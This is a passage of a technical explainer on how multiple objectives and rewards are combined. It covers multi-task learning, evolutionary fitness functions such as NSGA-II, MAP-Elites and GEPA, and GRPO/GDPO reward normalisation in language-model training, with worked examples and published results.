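| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Maze with lava | 0.37 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

In Super Mario, the researchers left one stage out of training, although its visual features all appeared in other stages. The algorithms scored almost nothing on it, which suggests they had memorised particular stages. In the lava maze, a specialist took efficient routes to its goals, while the generalist wandered and sometimes reached them by chance.

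These scores show that separate rewards don't produce general ability by themselves. They don't show that vector rewards make generalisation worse, because a single-reward agent isn't trying to cover a range of trade-offs. Some of the algorithms even work against general ability, because they store the best policies found so far and discard any that another policy dominates. Suppose one policy scores 900 on both objectives on a normal floor but falls over on ice, while another scores 300 on both on ice. If the algorithm compares these scores ignoring which floor they came from, it discards the only policy that works on ice.

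### When a plain sum is enough

Research on multi-task learning offers a different test. A neural network that does several tasks has a loss for each one, a number that measures its errors on that task. The simplest way to train the network is to minimise the sum of the losses. Specialised methods instead calculate a gradient for each task, the direction of parameter change that would increase that task's loss fastest, and combine the gradients more carefully than by adding them.

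A small example shows why this might help. Suppose the network has two parameters, and changing them in the direction (1, 0) would help task A most, while (−1, 1) would help task B most. The sum of these directions, (0, 1), does nothing for task A. PCGrad, a specialised method, removes from each direction the part that opposes the other task, leaving (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0, 1) for B. Their sum, (0.5, 1.5), helps both tasks.

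Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the plain sum with several specialised methods and found that none consistently beat it. They tested the methods on recognising overlapping digits, labelling 40 attributes of faces and interpreting street scenes, and on training a simulated robot arm by reinforcement learning on sets of 10 and 50 tasks. On the 50 robot tasks, one training run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other methods needed more than a week.

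Earlier studies had favoured PCGrad on the robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues got better results from the plain sum by using standard techniques from single-task learning, such as storing more past experience and putting the rewards of different tasks on a similar scale. They suspect that specialised methods help mainly by preventing overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely. One of these methods randomly deletes conflicting parts of the gradients, but on the face-labelling task, deleting parts at random without checking for conflict worked about as well.

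A larger study of language and vision tasks, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), found that weighted sums could match specialised methods if the weights were suitable. It left open whether the same is true of reinforcement learning.

Since then, researchers have found cases where the plain sum does worse than specialised methods. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, agree that it does as well when tasks are similar, because the specialised methods then give the tasks nearly equal weights. It did worse on harder problems. The table shows the average change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task.

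| Problem | Plain sum | Tuned fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit and redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

On the molecules, the plain sum's errors were on average more than twice those of separate networks. Gama and Grassi also measured how closely each task's gradient agreed with the average direction, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was about 0.7 on the problems where the plain sum kept up, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. So the plain sum did worse where the tasks conflicted more.

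Fixed weights closed nearly all of the gap, so a single sum could still produce good networks. But Gama and Grassi got those weights by first running a specialised method and recording its final values. The weights could also be unreliable, and with one set, results on the molecules ranged from about −50% to −95%.

Tasks may often conflict, but Gama and Grassi's results on the molecules show that frequent conflict doesn't by itself make fixed weights a bad choice. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues against fixed weights because the gradients for writing a medical report and for getting clinical details right pointed in opposing directions 53.8% of the time. In theory, weighted sums can miss some trade-offs altogether, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) identifies a common cause, which it calls gradient disagreement. Gama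 and Grassi think this limit may not apply to very large networks.

### Where separation helps

In multi-task learning, a robot arm can learn to open a drawer and press a button, then do each when asked, but a hungry and thirsty animal can't walk towards food and water at once if they lie in opposite directions. The success of plain sums across separate tasks is therefore only indirect evidence about conflicting rewards within one task. It does show that comparisons need a well-tuned single-objective baseline, which the experiments with Hopper and the four needs only partly provide.

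There is little evidence that separate rewards produce a better agent when conditions are stable and someone knows the right weight for each objective. Separate rewards are more useful when the right weights are unknown or vary from one world to another. Finding weights by trial and error also becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. A designer who tests every combination of five values per relative weight has to train five agents for two objectives, but nearly ten million for eleven objectives, which have ten relative weights.

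## How is a fitness function with several objectives designed?

Suppose an evolutionary search has produced five controllers for a delivery robot, each scored out of 10 for speed and for safety, and can keep only three. The fitness function determines which three it keeps.

| Candidate | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 2 |

A weighted sum that favours speed keeps A, E and B, while a method that never adds up the scores keeps A, B and C. To get either result, the designer first has to choose the objectives, put them on comparable scales and decide which to treat as limits. The designer then picks a rule for combining the rest and decides whether the search should end with one policy or a set.

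### Choosing the objectives

Designers rarely know all their objectives in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary search for programs. They spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that guided the search towards valid solutions.

Some objectives are there only to help the search. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, gives the example of a program that plays matches. If the score is the number of wins, many candidates tie, and the search can't tell a near miss from a bad loss. The guide suggests adding a smaller reward for points:

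$$\text{score}=\text{matches won}+w\cdot\frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}},\qquad w<1$$

With $w=0.9$, a candidate with two wins and every possible point scores 2.9, which is still less than the 3 scored by a candidate with three wins and no points. With $w=3$, the first candidate would score 5, and the search would favour collecting points over winning.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used a similar signal in its search for faster ways to multiply matrices. The goal was to minimize the number of multiplications, but the evaluator also measured how many random starting points led to the best result, so two programs with the same best result could get different scores. The search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

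Qualities such as simplicity are hard to calculate, so Novikov and colleagues allow a language model to grade them. Google Cloud advises against using such grades directly, because they are slow and noisy and a search quickly exploits them. It recommends showing an expert pairs of outputs, asking which is better, and fitting a statistical model to the answers. The fitted model then supplies the score. The score is still a proxy, so a long search may find candidates that the model overrates.

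### Putting scores on comparable scales

If one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 5,000, the smaller one barely affects an unweighted sum. Google Cloud suggests dividing each metric by its starting value, so that they all begin at 1. The result then depends heavily on the starting program. If accuracy starts at 1%, reaching 50% raises its score to 50, while doubling the speed raises the speed score only to 2.

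Multiplying or dividing scores avoids the need for common units, but it can make the total too sensitive to small changes in one score. If the score is accuracy divided by response time, cutting the time from 2 milliseconds to 1 doubles the score, while cutting it from 100 to 99 raises it by about 1%. The guide recommends sums for this reason.

It also advises enlarging tiny differences so that the language model can detect them, although the *DeltaEvolve* results suggest that ranking the programs correctly matters more.

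### Deciding which objectives are limits

An objective can be a pass-or-fail threshold if improving beyond a certain level has no benefit. Google Cloud's guide treats correctness this way. A program that gives wrong answers gets a failing score, however fast it is. The guide calls this rule the main defence against programs that game the metric.

A pass/fail limit gives no guidance when every candidate fails. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, propose a rule for comparing two candidates:

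- If only one meets the limits, it wins.
- If neither does, the one with the smaller total violation wins.
- If both do, the objectives decide.

The rule never weighs a violation against an objective, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. If the delivery robot must score at least 5 for safety, then B, D and C meet the limit and rank in that order by speed. A and E are the fastest but don't meet it.

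Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps and need one number to follow. They can use a penalty that adjusts itself. To maximise $J_1$ while keeping $J_2$ at or above $d$, the algorithm trains on

$$J_1(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_2(\pi)-d\big)$$

and regularly updates the penalty weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(d-J_2(\pi))\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays within it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but the policy may oscillate around the limit.

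This happens with the five candidates if $d=5$, $\eta=0.25$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0. A wins the first round because it is fastest. It falls 4 points short on safety, so $\lambda$ rises to 1 and B takes the lead. B exceeds the safety minimum by 1 point, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.25 each round until it reaches 0.5, where A wins again. The search then settles into a cycle of one round of A and four of B. Average safety over the cycle is 5, but stopping training in a round that A wins produces a robot with a safety score of 1. Smaller steps and more gradual policy changes reduce the swings.

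### Choosing a combining rule

With a weighted sum, the fitness of candidate $x$ is

$$F(x)=\sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the candidate's score on objective $i$. This rule typically fails when a high score on one objective makes up for a terrible score on another. It also misses some good compromises, whatever the weights, as in the example of the two farms.

The Chebyshev rule judges a candidate by its worst shortfall. It starts from an ideal point $z^*$, which lists the best available score on each objective, and looks for the candidate with the lowest value of

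$$F(x)=\max_i\, w_i\big(z_i^*-f_i(x)\big)$$

The ideal point for the robot is (9, 9). With weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety, the two rules give these results:

| Candidate | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Chebyshev (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 | max(0, 2.4) = 2.4 |
| B | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.0 | max(2.1, 0.9) = 2.1 |
| C | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 | max(5.6, 0) = 5.6 |
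| D | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.0 | max(2.8, 1.2) = 2.8 |
| E | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 | max(0.7, 2.1) = 2.1 |

Both rules keep A, B and E, but the Chebyshev rule ranks A third instead of first. With equal weights, it keeps D instead of A.

The Chebyshev rule can also find compromises that weighted sums miss. Between the two farms, options A and B scored (10, 0) and (0, 10), and option C scored (4, 4). With both weights equal to 1, C's worst shortfall is 6, while A's and B's are 10, so the rule chooses C. In the control problems of *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), trying all possible weights recovers the whole Pareto front.

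This rule fails by ignoring everything except the worst shortfall. Candidates with scores of (6, 6) and (6, 8) tie under equal weights, although one is clearly better. In general, the rule guarantees only that no other candidate is better on every objective at once, a property that *Few for Many* (2024) calls weak Pareto optimality. A smoother version fixes this:

$$F_\mu(x)=\mu\log\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i^*-f_i(x))}{\mu}\right)$$

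With weights of 1 and $\mu=1$, (6, 8) gets 3.1 and (6, 6) gets 3.7, so (6, 8) wins. $\mu$ controls how much shortfalls other than the largest count. In the farm example, $\mu=5$ still selects the compromise, but with $\mu=20$ the rule behaves more like a sum and selects an extreme. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) proves that this problem doesn't arise if the front is convex, meaning it bulges outwards.

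*GraphAllocBench* (2026) tried several rules for combining objectives in reinforcement learning and found the smooth version the most reliable on fronts that curve strongly inwards. The ideal point, meaning the best possible score on each objective, isn't known in advance, so the paper used an estimate that was updated during training.

Strict priority compares candidates on the most important objective and looks at the next one only if they tie:

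$$x\succ y\iff f_1(x)>f_1(y)\ \text{ or }\ \big[f_1(x)=f_1(y)\ \text{and}\ f_2(x)>f_2(y)\big]$$

Its weakness is that exact ties are rare. A threshold $t$ can remedy this by replacing $f_1(x)$ with $\min(f_1(x),t)$, so that all candidates that reach the threshold tie on the first objective. Putting safety first, up to a score of 5, ranks the robots B, D, C, just as the limit did. The score for matches and points is also a strict priority, and it fits into one number because wins are whole numbers.

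An evolutionary search can combine objectives in more ways than an agent that learns from rewards, because it ranks whole policies. For example, no single reward can favour a coin flip between the two farms over always choosing the same one, but a fitness function can if it averages each farm's score over many seasons and then takes the lower average.

### Softening the worst case

Judging only by the worst objective can stop an agent from acting at all. If each action has a 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives, and these chances are independent, about 96% of actions will harm at least one. Doing nothing harms none, so it scores best. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas call this decision paralysis in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021). They propose functions that penalise losses heavily but still give some credit for gains.

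Their rule transforms the value $x_i$ of each objective separately and adds up the results, $U=\sum_i f(c_i x_i)$, where $c_i$ sets the scale. A value of zero means no better or worse than doing nothing. The most successful function, SFELLA, is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & x\le 0\end{cases}$$

A gain of 3 is worth 1.4, while a loss of 3 costs 19. They also tested three alternatives:

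- ELA uses $1-e^{-x}$ everywhere, so no gain is ever worth more than 1.
- LELA adds $x$ to that formula, so large gains keep counting.
- SEBA uses $x$ for the main task and $-x^2$ for violations of safety objectives.

If a score of 5 counts as zero for the delivery robot, B gets 1.4 under SFELLA, D gets 0, E gets −17.7, and A and C get about −52 each, so B, D and E survive.

Smith and colleagues trained agents in four small grid worlds with a reward for the task and a penalty for side effects. In one, the agent had to deliver bottles without dropping and breaking them. As a benchmark, they used the best method from earlier work, a strict priority rule with a threshold. To test how well each rule worked with badly chosen scales, they multiplied one of the two signals by factors from 0.01 to 100. The table shows average scores during training in the bottle world.

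| Rule | Original scales | Task reward × 100 | Side-effect penalty × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFELLA | 5.57 | 5.38 | −4.33 |
| ELA | 4.61 | −16.27 | 4.00 |
| LELA | 0.56 | 1.67 | −3.11 |
| SEBA | 0.94 | −0.28 | 2.03 |
| Priority with threshold | 2.55 | 2.04 | −0.21 |

SFELLA performed well with a larger task reward but badly with a larger penalty. ELA's performance collapsed when the task reward grew, because it gives nearly the same value to all large gains. The scores are also erratic, so small differences between them mean little. For example, LELA scored 5.39 with the penalty multiplied by 10, far above its scores with multipliers of 1 and 100.

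By the end of training, SFELLA and the other new rules were nearly level with the benchmark, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes during training. The score used to judge them was itself a weighted sum, in which side effects counted 10 to 50 times as much as the task. These functions also still need sensible scales. Smith and colleagues designed them for values between about −3 and 3, and SFELLA turns a loss of 50 into a penalty of about $5\times10^{21}$.

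### Selection without a sum

NSGA-II, the algorithm that Deb and colleagues introduced in 2002, selects candidates without combining their scores. In each generation, $N$ parents produce $N$ children, and the algorithm chooses the next $N$ parents from all of them:

1. It finds every candidate that no other candidate dominates. These form the first front.
2. It sets them aside and repeats the process to find the second front, and so on.
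3. It fills the next generation one front at a time.
4. If a front doesn't fit, it keeps the members with the most space around them.

The measure of space is the crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front by score and finds the gap between a candidate's two neighbours. It divides this gap by the range of scores on that objective and adds up the results:

$$d(x)=\sum_i\frac{f_i(\text{next above }x)-f_i(\text{next below }x)}{f_i^{\max}-f_i^{\min}}$$

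Candidates at either end of an objective get an infinite distance, so the extremes usually survive.

Among the five robots, B dominates D because it scores 6 on both objectives, while D scores 5. No robot dominates A, B, C or E, so these four make up the first front, and D is alone in the second. The first front has four members, but only three places are available. The front's scores on each objective run from 1 to 9, a range of 8.

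| Candidate | Speed gap | Safety gap | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | End of the range | End of the range | Infinite |
| B | (8 − 1)/8 = 0.875 | (9 − 2)/8 = 0.875 | 1.75 |
| C | End of the range | End of the range | Infinite |
| E | (9 − 6)/8 = 0.375 | (6 − 1)/8 = 0.625 | 1.00 |

A, B and C survive. E is the second-best candidate under the weighted sum, but the search drops it because it offers much the same trade-off as A, and keeps C, which barely moves. Keeping C is useful if nobody knows yet how much safety matters, but not if the robot has to be fast.

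Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two rival algorithms on nine two-objective problems. NSGA-II spread its solutions most evenly along the front on all nine problems and came closest to the true front on seven.

A designer who wants a few policies rather than a whole front can also score them as a set. *Few for Many* applies the Chebyshev rule to a set of solutions and judges each objective by the set's best member on that objective. If the set contains two robots, the best pair is A and C, because one of them is ideal on each objective. This makes sense if the owner can use a different robot for each job, but an owner who must use one robot for everything would do better with B.

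### When almost nothing dominates anything else

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If the scores on $m$ objectives are random and independent, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is $2^{1-m}$, which is 1 in 2 with two objectives, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. Out of 100 random candidates, about 5 are on the first front with two objectives, 14 with three, 44 with five and more than 90 with ten. When nearly every candidate is on the first front, selection depends almost entirely on the crowding distance.

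Crowding distance also becomes less reliable with more than two objectives. On a front with two objectives, sorting by speed gives the reverse of sorting by safety, so each candidate has the same neighbours on both. With three objectives, a candidate's neighbours on one objective may be far from it on the others. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, studied a simple problem in which every solution is on the front, so the algorithm only has to find them all. They proved that with three or more objectives the algorithm's running time grows exponentially, even with a large population.

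*Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) proves a similar result for another problem with four or more objectives. Most candidates have a crowding distance of zero, so the algorithm discards some of them at random and keeps losing parts of the front. Both proofs concern covering the entire front, but a designer may be happy with a few good trade-offs.

Google Cloud recommends using three to five metrics at most. It warns that with more, almost every program is best on some metric, and the search spends most of its time improving trivial or noisy ones. The usual remedy is to merge related metrics into weighted sums, which again requires choosing weights.

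### Losing the stepping stones

A search may need to keep candidates that score badly at first. For example, robots might be evolved to escape a maze whose exit is just behind a wall. If fitness is based on straight-line distance to the exit, robots that press against the wall score well, and robots that set off on the long way round score badly. A search that discards the low scorers loses candidates that could have led to a solution.

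Novelty search drops the objective altogether. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones, measured by the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours $b_j$:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{distance}\big(b(x),b_j\big)$$

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes, defining a robot's behaviour as its final position. In the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the same algorithm found it in 3 when fitness was based on distance to the exit. But when they opened the outer wall of a maze, novelty search also failed in most runs, because robots could keep finding new positions outside. Rewarding novelty works best when agents have few ways to behave differently without making progress.

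Quality-diversity methods reward candidates for performing well and for differing from one another. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune proposed in 2015, divides candidates into cells by features such as size or style of movement and keeps the best candidate in each cell. Unlike with an objective, no value of these features counts as better than another. A candidate competes only with others in its cell, so a mediocre one can survive if it is unusual.

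Antoine Cully and colleagues used this method in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They classified each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, with five levels per leg, which gives $5^6=15{,}625$ cells. The search filled about 13,000 of them. When the researchers damaged the robot, it tried promising gaits from this collection, which a search for the fastest gait alone would not have produced, and in under two minutes it found one that worked.

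Having several objectives doesn't by itself preserve the intermediate solutions that lead to better ones. One of Deb and colleagues' test problems has about 794 billion false fronts, which are sets of solutions that small changes can't improve, although better solutions exist elsewhere. NSGA-II got stuck on these fronts until the researchers allowed larger mutations.

### Evolution with language models

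AlphaEvolve combines several of these ideas. Its database of programs draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, in which separate populations evolve side by side. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve balances performance against diversity in features such as program length and complexity. When a user supplies several metrics, Google Cloud's version keeps the best program on each one and also maintains a Pareto front. Of the five robots, A and C would be kept as the best on each metric, and the Pareto front would add B and E.

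Novikov and colleagues report that optimising several metrics often improves results even if only one of them matters. They suggest that programs which excel by different standards tend to have different structures, so the language model is given more varied examples and produces more varied ideas. This would fit *DeltaEvolve*'s finding that scores help mainly by determining which programs the model is given.

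However, Novikov and colleagues give no figures for this claim. Results got worse whenever they removed other parts of the system, such as evolution itself or the background information in the prompts, but they didn't test removing the extra metrics. Extra metrics might also help by giving partial credit, like the points in the match example, or any other source of variety might work equally well. A test would need to compare one metric with several while keeping the budget and the rest of the system the same. Researchers outside Google could run it on *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

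The evidence is better for Pareto-based selection of prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few problems. A language model reads the results, including any error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those problems, it joins the pool of prompts.

GEPA treats every example in a validation set as a separate objective when it chooses which prompt to rewrite next. Suppose prompt P solves problems 1, 2 and 3, Q solves only problem 4, and R solves 1 and 2. R has a better average than Q, but GEPA never picks R because P dominates it, solving both of R's problems and one more. GEPA picks P three times as often as Q, because P is among the best on three problems and Q on one. Always choosing the prompt with the best average would ignore Q, the only one that solves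 problem 4.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection method while keeping the rest of the system unchanged. They used Qwen3 8B on four tasks: answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), following detailed instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer), and getting help from another model without revealing private information (PUPA).

| Which prompt to rewrite | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
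|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Always the best | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| One of the best four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's selection | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

In a limited test on four tasks with one model, GEPA's selection method produced twice the improvement of the greedy method, which always rewrites the best prompt. One run showed the stepping-stone problem on a small scale, when the greedy method found one better prompt and then used the rest of its budget without improving on it.

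GEPA also beat GRPO by an average of 54.9 to 48.9 on six tasks, with about a sixth as many attempts, though GRPO did better on competition mathematics, 38% to 32%. The comparison is weaker evidence about selection, because GEPA also learns from written feedback and changes prompts instead of the model's parameters.

Specialist prompts might be even more valuable if the search could combine their strengths. Adding a step that merges prompts from different lineages raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) has since applied GEPA's selection to whole agents, where the search can rewrite the agent's code as well as its prompts.

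GEPA treats hundreds of examples as separate objectives, and with so many, it can happen that no prompt dominates any other. GEPA avoids much of this problem by considering only prompts that are best on at least one example and favouring those that are best on many. Google Cloud warns that giving AlphaEvolve separate scores for five benchmarks could make programs fit some of them too closely. Giving it only the total produced programs that did better on new benchmarks. GEPA uses separate scores to choose parents, but it returns the prompt with the highest average, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) notes.

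## How are several rewards combined when language models are trained?

An evolutionary search can keep a different candidate for each objective, but developers of language models usually train a single network, so each training step has to combine all the rewards into one update to its parameters. Most published recipes add the rewards together. Newer methods combine them at a later stage, and much of their reported advantage comes from changing how much each reward counts.

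### What goes into the mix

Rewards for language models usually come from some of these sources:

- A correctness check compares the final answer with a known one or runs a program's tests.
- A preference score comes from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer.
- A format check looks for required parts, such as reasoning and answer in separate sections.
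- A length term discourages answers that are too long or too short.
- A safety score, often from a second reward model, penalises harmful answers.
- A rubric lists criteria for a particular question, and another language model checks the answer against them.

Length terms can encourage either longer or shorter responses. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for reasoning at greater length, up to 512 words. The maths experiments in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a point for staying within 4,000 tokens. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a length penalty that is heavier on easier questions, with difficulty judged by how often the model solves them.

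Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its model Kimi k1.5 documents one such combination. The model writes several answers to a question, and an answer of length $\ell_i$ gets the length score

$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

if it is correct. A wrong answer gets the same score or zero, whichever is lower. Correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would therefore score 0.5, 0 and −0.5, while wrong ones would score 0, 0 and −0.5, so a wrong answer never gains from being short. Moonshot multiplies this score by a weight, which it doesn't publish, and adds it to the correctness reward. It leaves the length score out at the start of training because it can slow early learning.

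DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 lists three rewards for reasoning and agent tasks: a rule-based check of the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a language model grades each answer against a rubric for that prompt.

A rubric can itself be a weighted sum. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$ and a mark $c_j$ of 0 or 1, and calculate

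$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Showing a language model the whole rubric and asking it for one overall score generally worked better than adding up separate marks for each criterion, though listing the criteria separately was still useful.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long safety reports on their models, but these rarely include reward formulas or weights. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) is a partial exception. It describes training models on the sum of a preference score and a weighted score for following rules, such as refusing without being judgemental. An automatic procedure fits the weights to examples of better and worse answers. Outsiders still can't tell how developers balance rewards when training today's strongest models.

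### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, measures each answer against the average of its group. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so using the average saves memory, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. In its full form, GRPO also divides by the group's spread:

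$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation. GRPO also limits how far the advantage $A_i$ can move any probability in one update.

Dividing by the spread gives rare outcomes more influence. If 8 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.97, but if only one is right, its advantage is 3.75. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.5 and 0.94. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias, but notes that removing the division gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be valuable to learn from.

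Dividing by the spread can also cancel a designer's weights. Suppose all the answers to a question are wrong and differ only in length. With a weight of 0.25 on length, each answer's total is 0 or 0.25. After the division, these totals produce the same advantages as 0 and 1 would, so the lower weight has no effect on this question.

### The flaw that GDPO targets

Suppose two rewards each give an answer 1 if it meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the model writes two answers to each question. On one question, the worse answer meets neither criterion and the better one meets one, so the totals are (0, 1). On another, the worse answer again meets neither but the better one meets both, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives both pairs advantages of about (−0.71, 0.71), so the model gets no stronger a training signal for meeting two criteria than for meeting one.

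Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, propose normalising each reward before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of answer $i$ on reward $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's average and spread on that reward, and $w_k$ is its weight. In the example, the better answer now gets an advantage of 0.71 for meeting one criterion and 1.41 for meeting both. The method, called GDPO, then rescales the advantages over the whole batch of questions, which keeps their overall size steady without changing the ratio between these two values.

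The flaw mostly affects comparisons between questions. If four answers to one question have totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives the last two advantages of 0.26 and 1.31, so it does distinguish meeting one criterion from meeting two. GDPO can also lose differences between answers. If three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and the rewards have equal weights, the normalised scores cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues use this same example to argue that GDPO preserves the difference.

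Normalising first has another effect that may matter more. In the tool-use task below, correctness ranges from −3 to 3, while format is worth only 0 or 1. Here is what happens to four invented answers:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, right format | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Right call, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong call, right format | −3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
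| Wrong call, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Correctness dominates under GRPO, whereas GDPO gives format equal influence, so a correct call in the wrong format scores no higher than a wrong call in the right format. A plain sum with a weight of 6 on format would rank these answers the same way. GDPO therefore still uses a weighted sum, but it sets the effective weights separately for each question, according to how much the answers differ.

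### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. For tool use, they trained small Qwen2.5 models five times with each method and tested them on a standard set of function-calling problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
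| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division would also separate (0, 1) from (0, 2), but in this test the model trained without it didn't learn the format at all. GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller with the 3-billion-parameter model, at 40.9% to 39.2% on accuracy and 82.2% to 81.6% on format.

In the maths experiments, an answer scored 1 for being correct and 1 for being at most 4,000 tokens long, so a short wrong answer and a long correct one both scored 1. Liu and colleagues also tried giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the competition problems of AIME 2024.

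| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the simpler length reward, both methods shortened the answers but made them less accurate. The same happened with the other two models in the study. GDPO beat GRPO on AIME but did not beat the model it started from, and for Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 56.9%. Making the length reward conditional on correctness helped about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO, and only the model trained with both changes beat the original 7-billion-parameter model.

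For programming, the basic rewards were for passing tests and for keeping correct solutions short. Adding a reward for code that runs without errors cut the bug rate on one set of problems from 14.1% to 3.9% with GRPO, and from 13.2% to 2.5% with GDPO, while pass rates rose or barely fell. Adding the reward made a much larger difference than the choice between these two methods of combining rewards.

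*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two runs differed only in whether the rewards were normalised before or after they were added. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised first, but peaked early and then drifted down when they were added first. The paper's explanation is that the reward with the larger spread dominates a plain sum, as correctness does in the four-answer example.

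### Changing the weights during training

A reward may deserve less weight once the model has mastered it. *SAW* (2026) tracked a model learning tool use and found that correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing. Its method adjusts the weights to the stage of training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduces a reward's weight as the model's score on it approaches the maximum. Without this adjustment, the method is the same as GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards, but does not claim that this always improves on GDPO.

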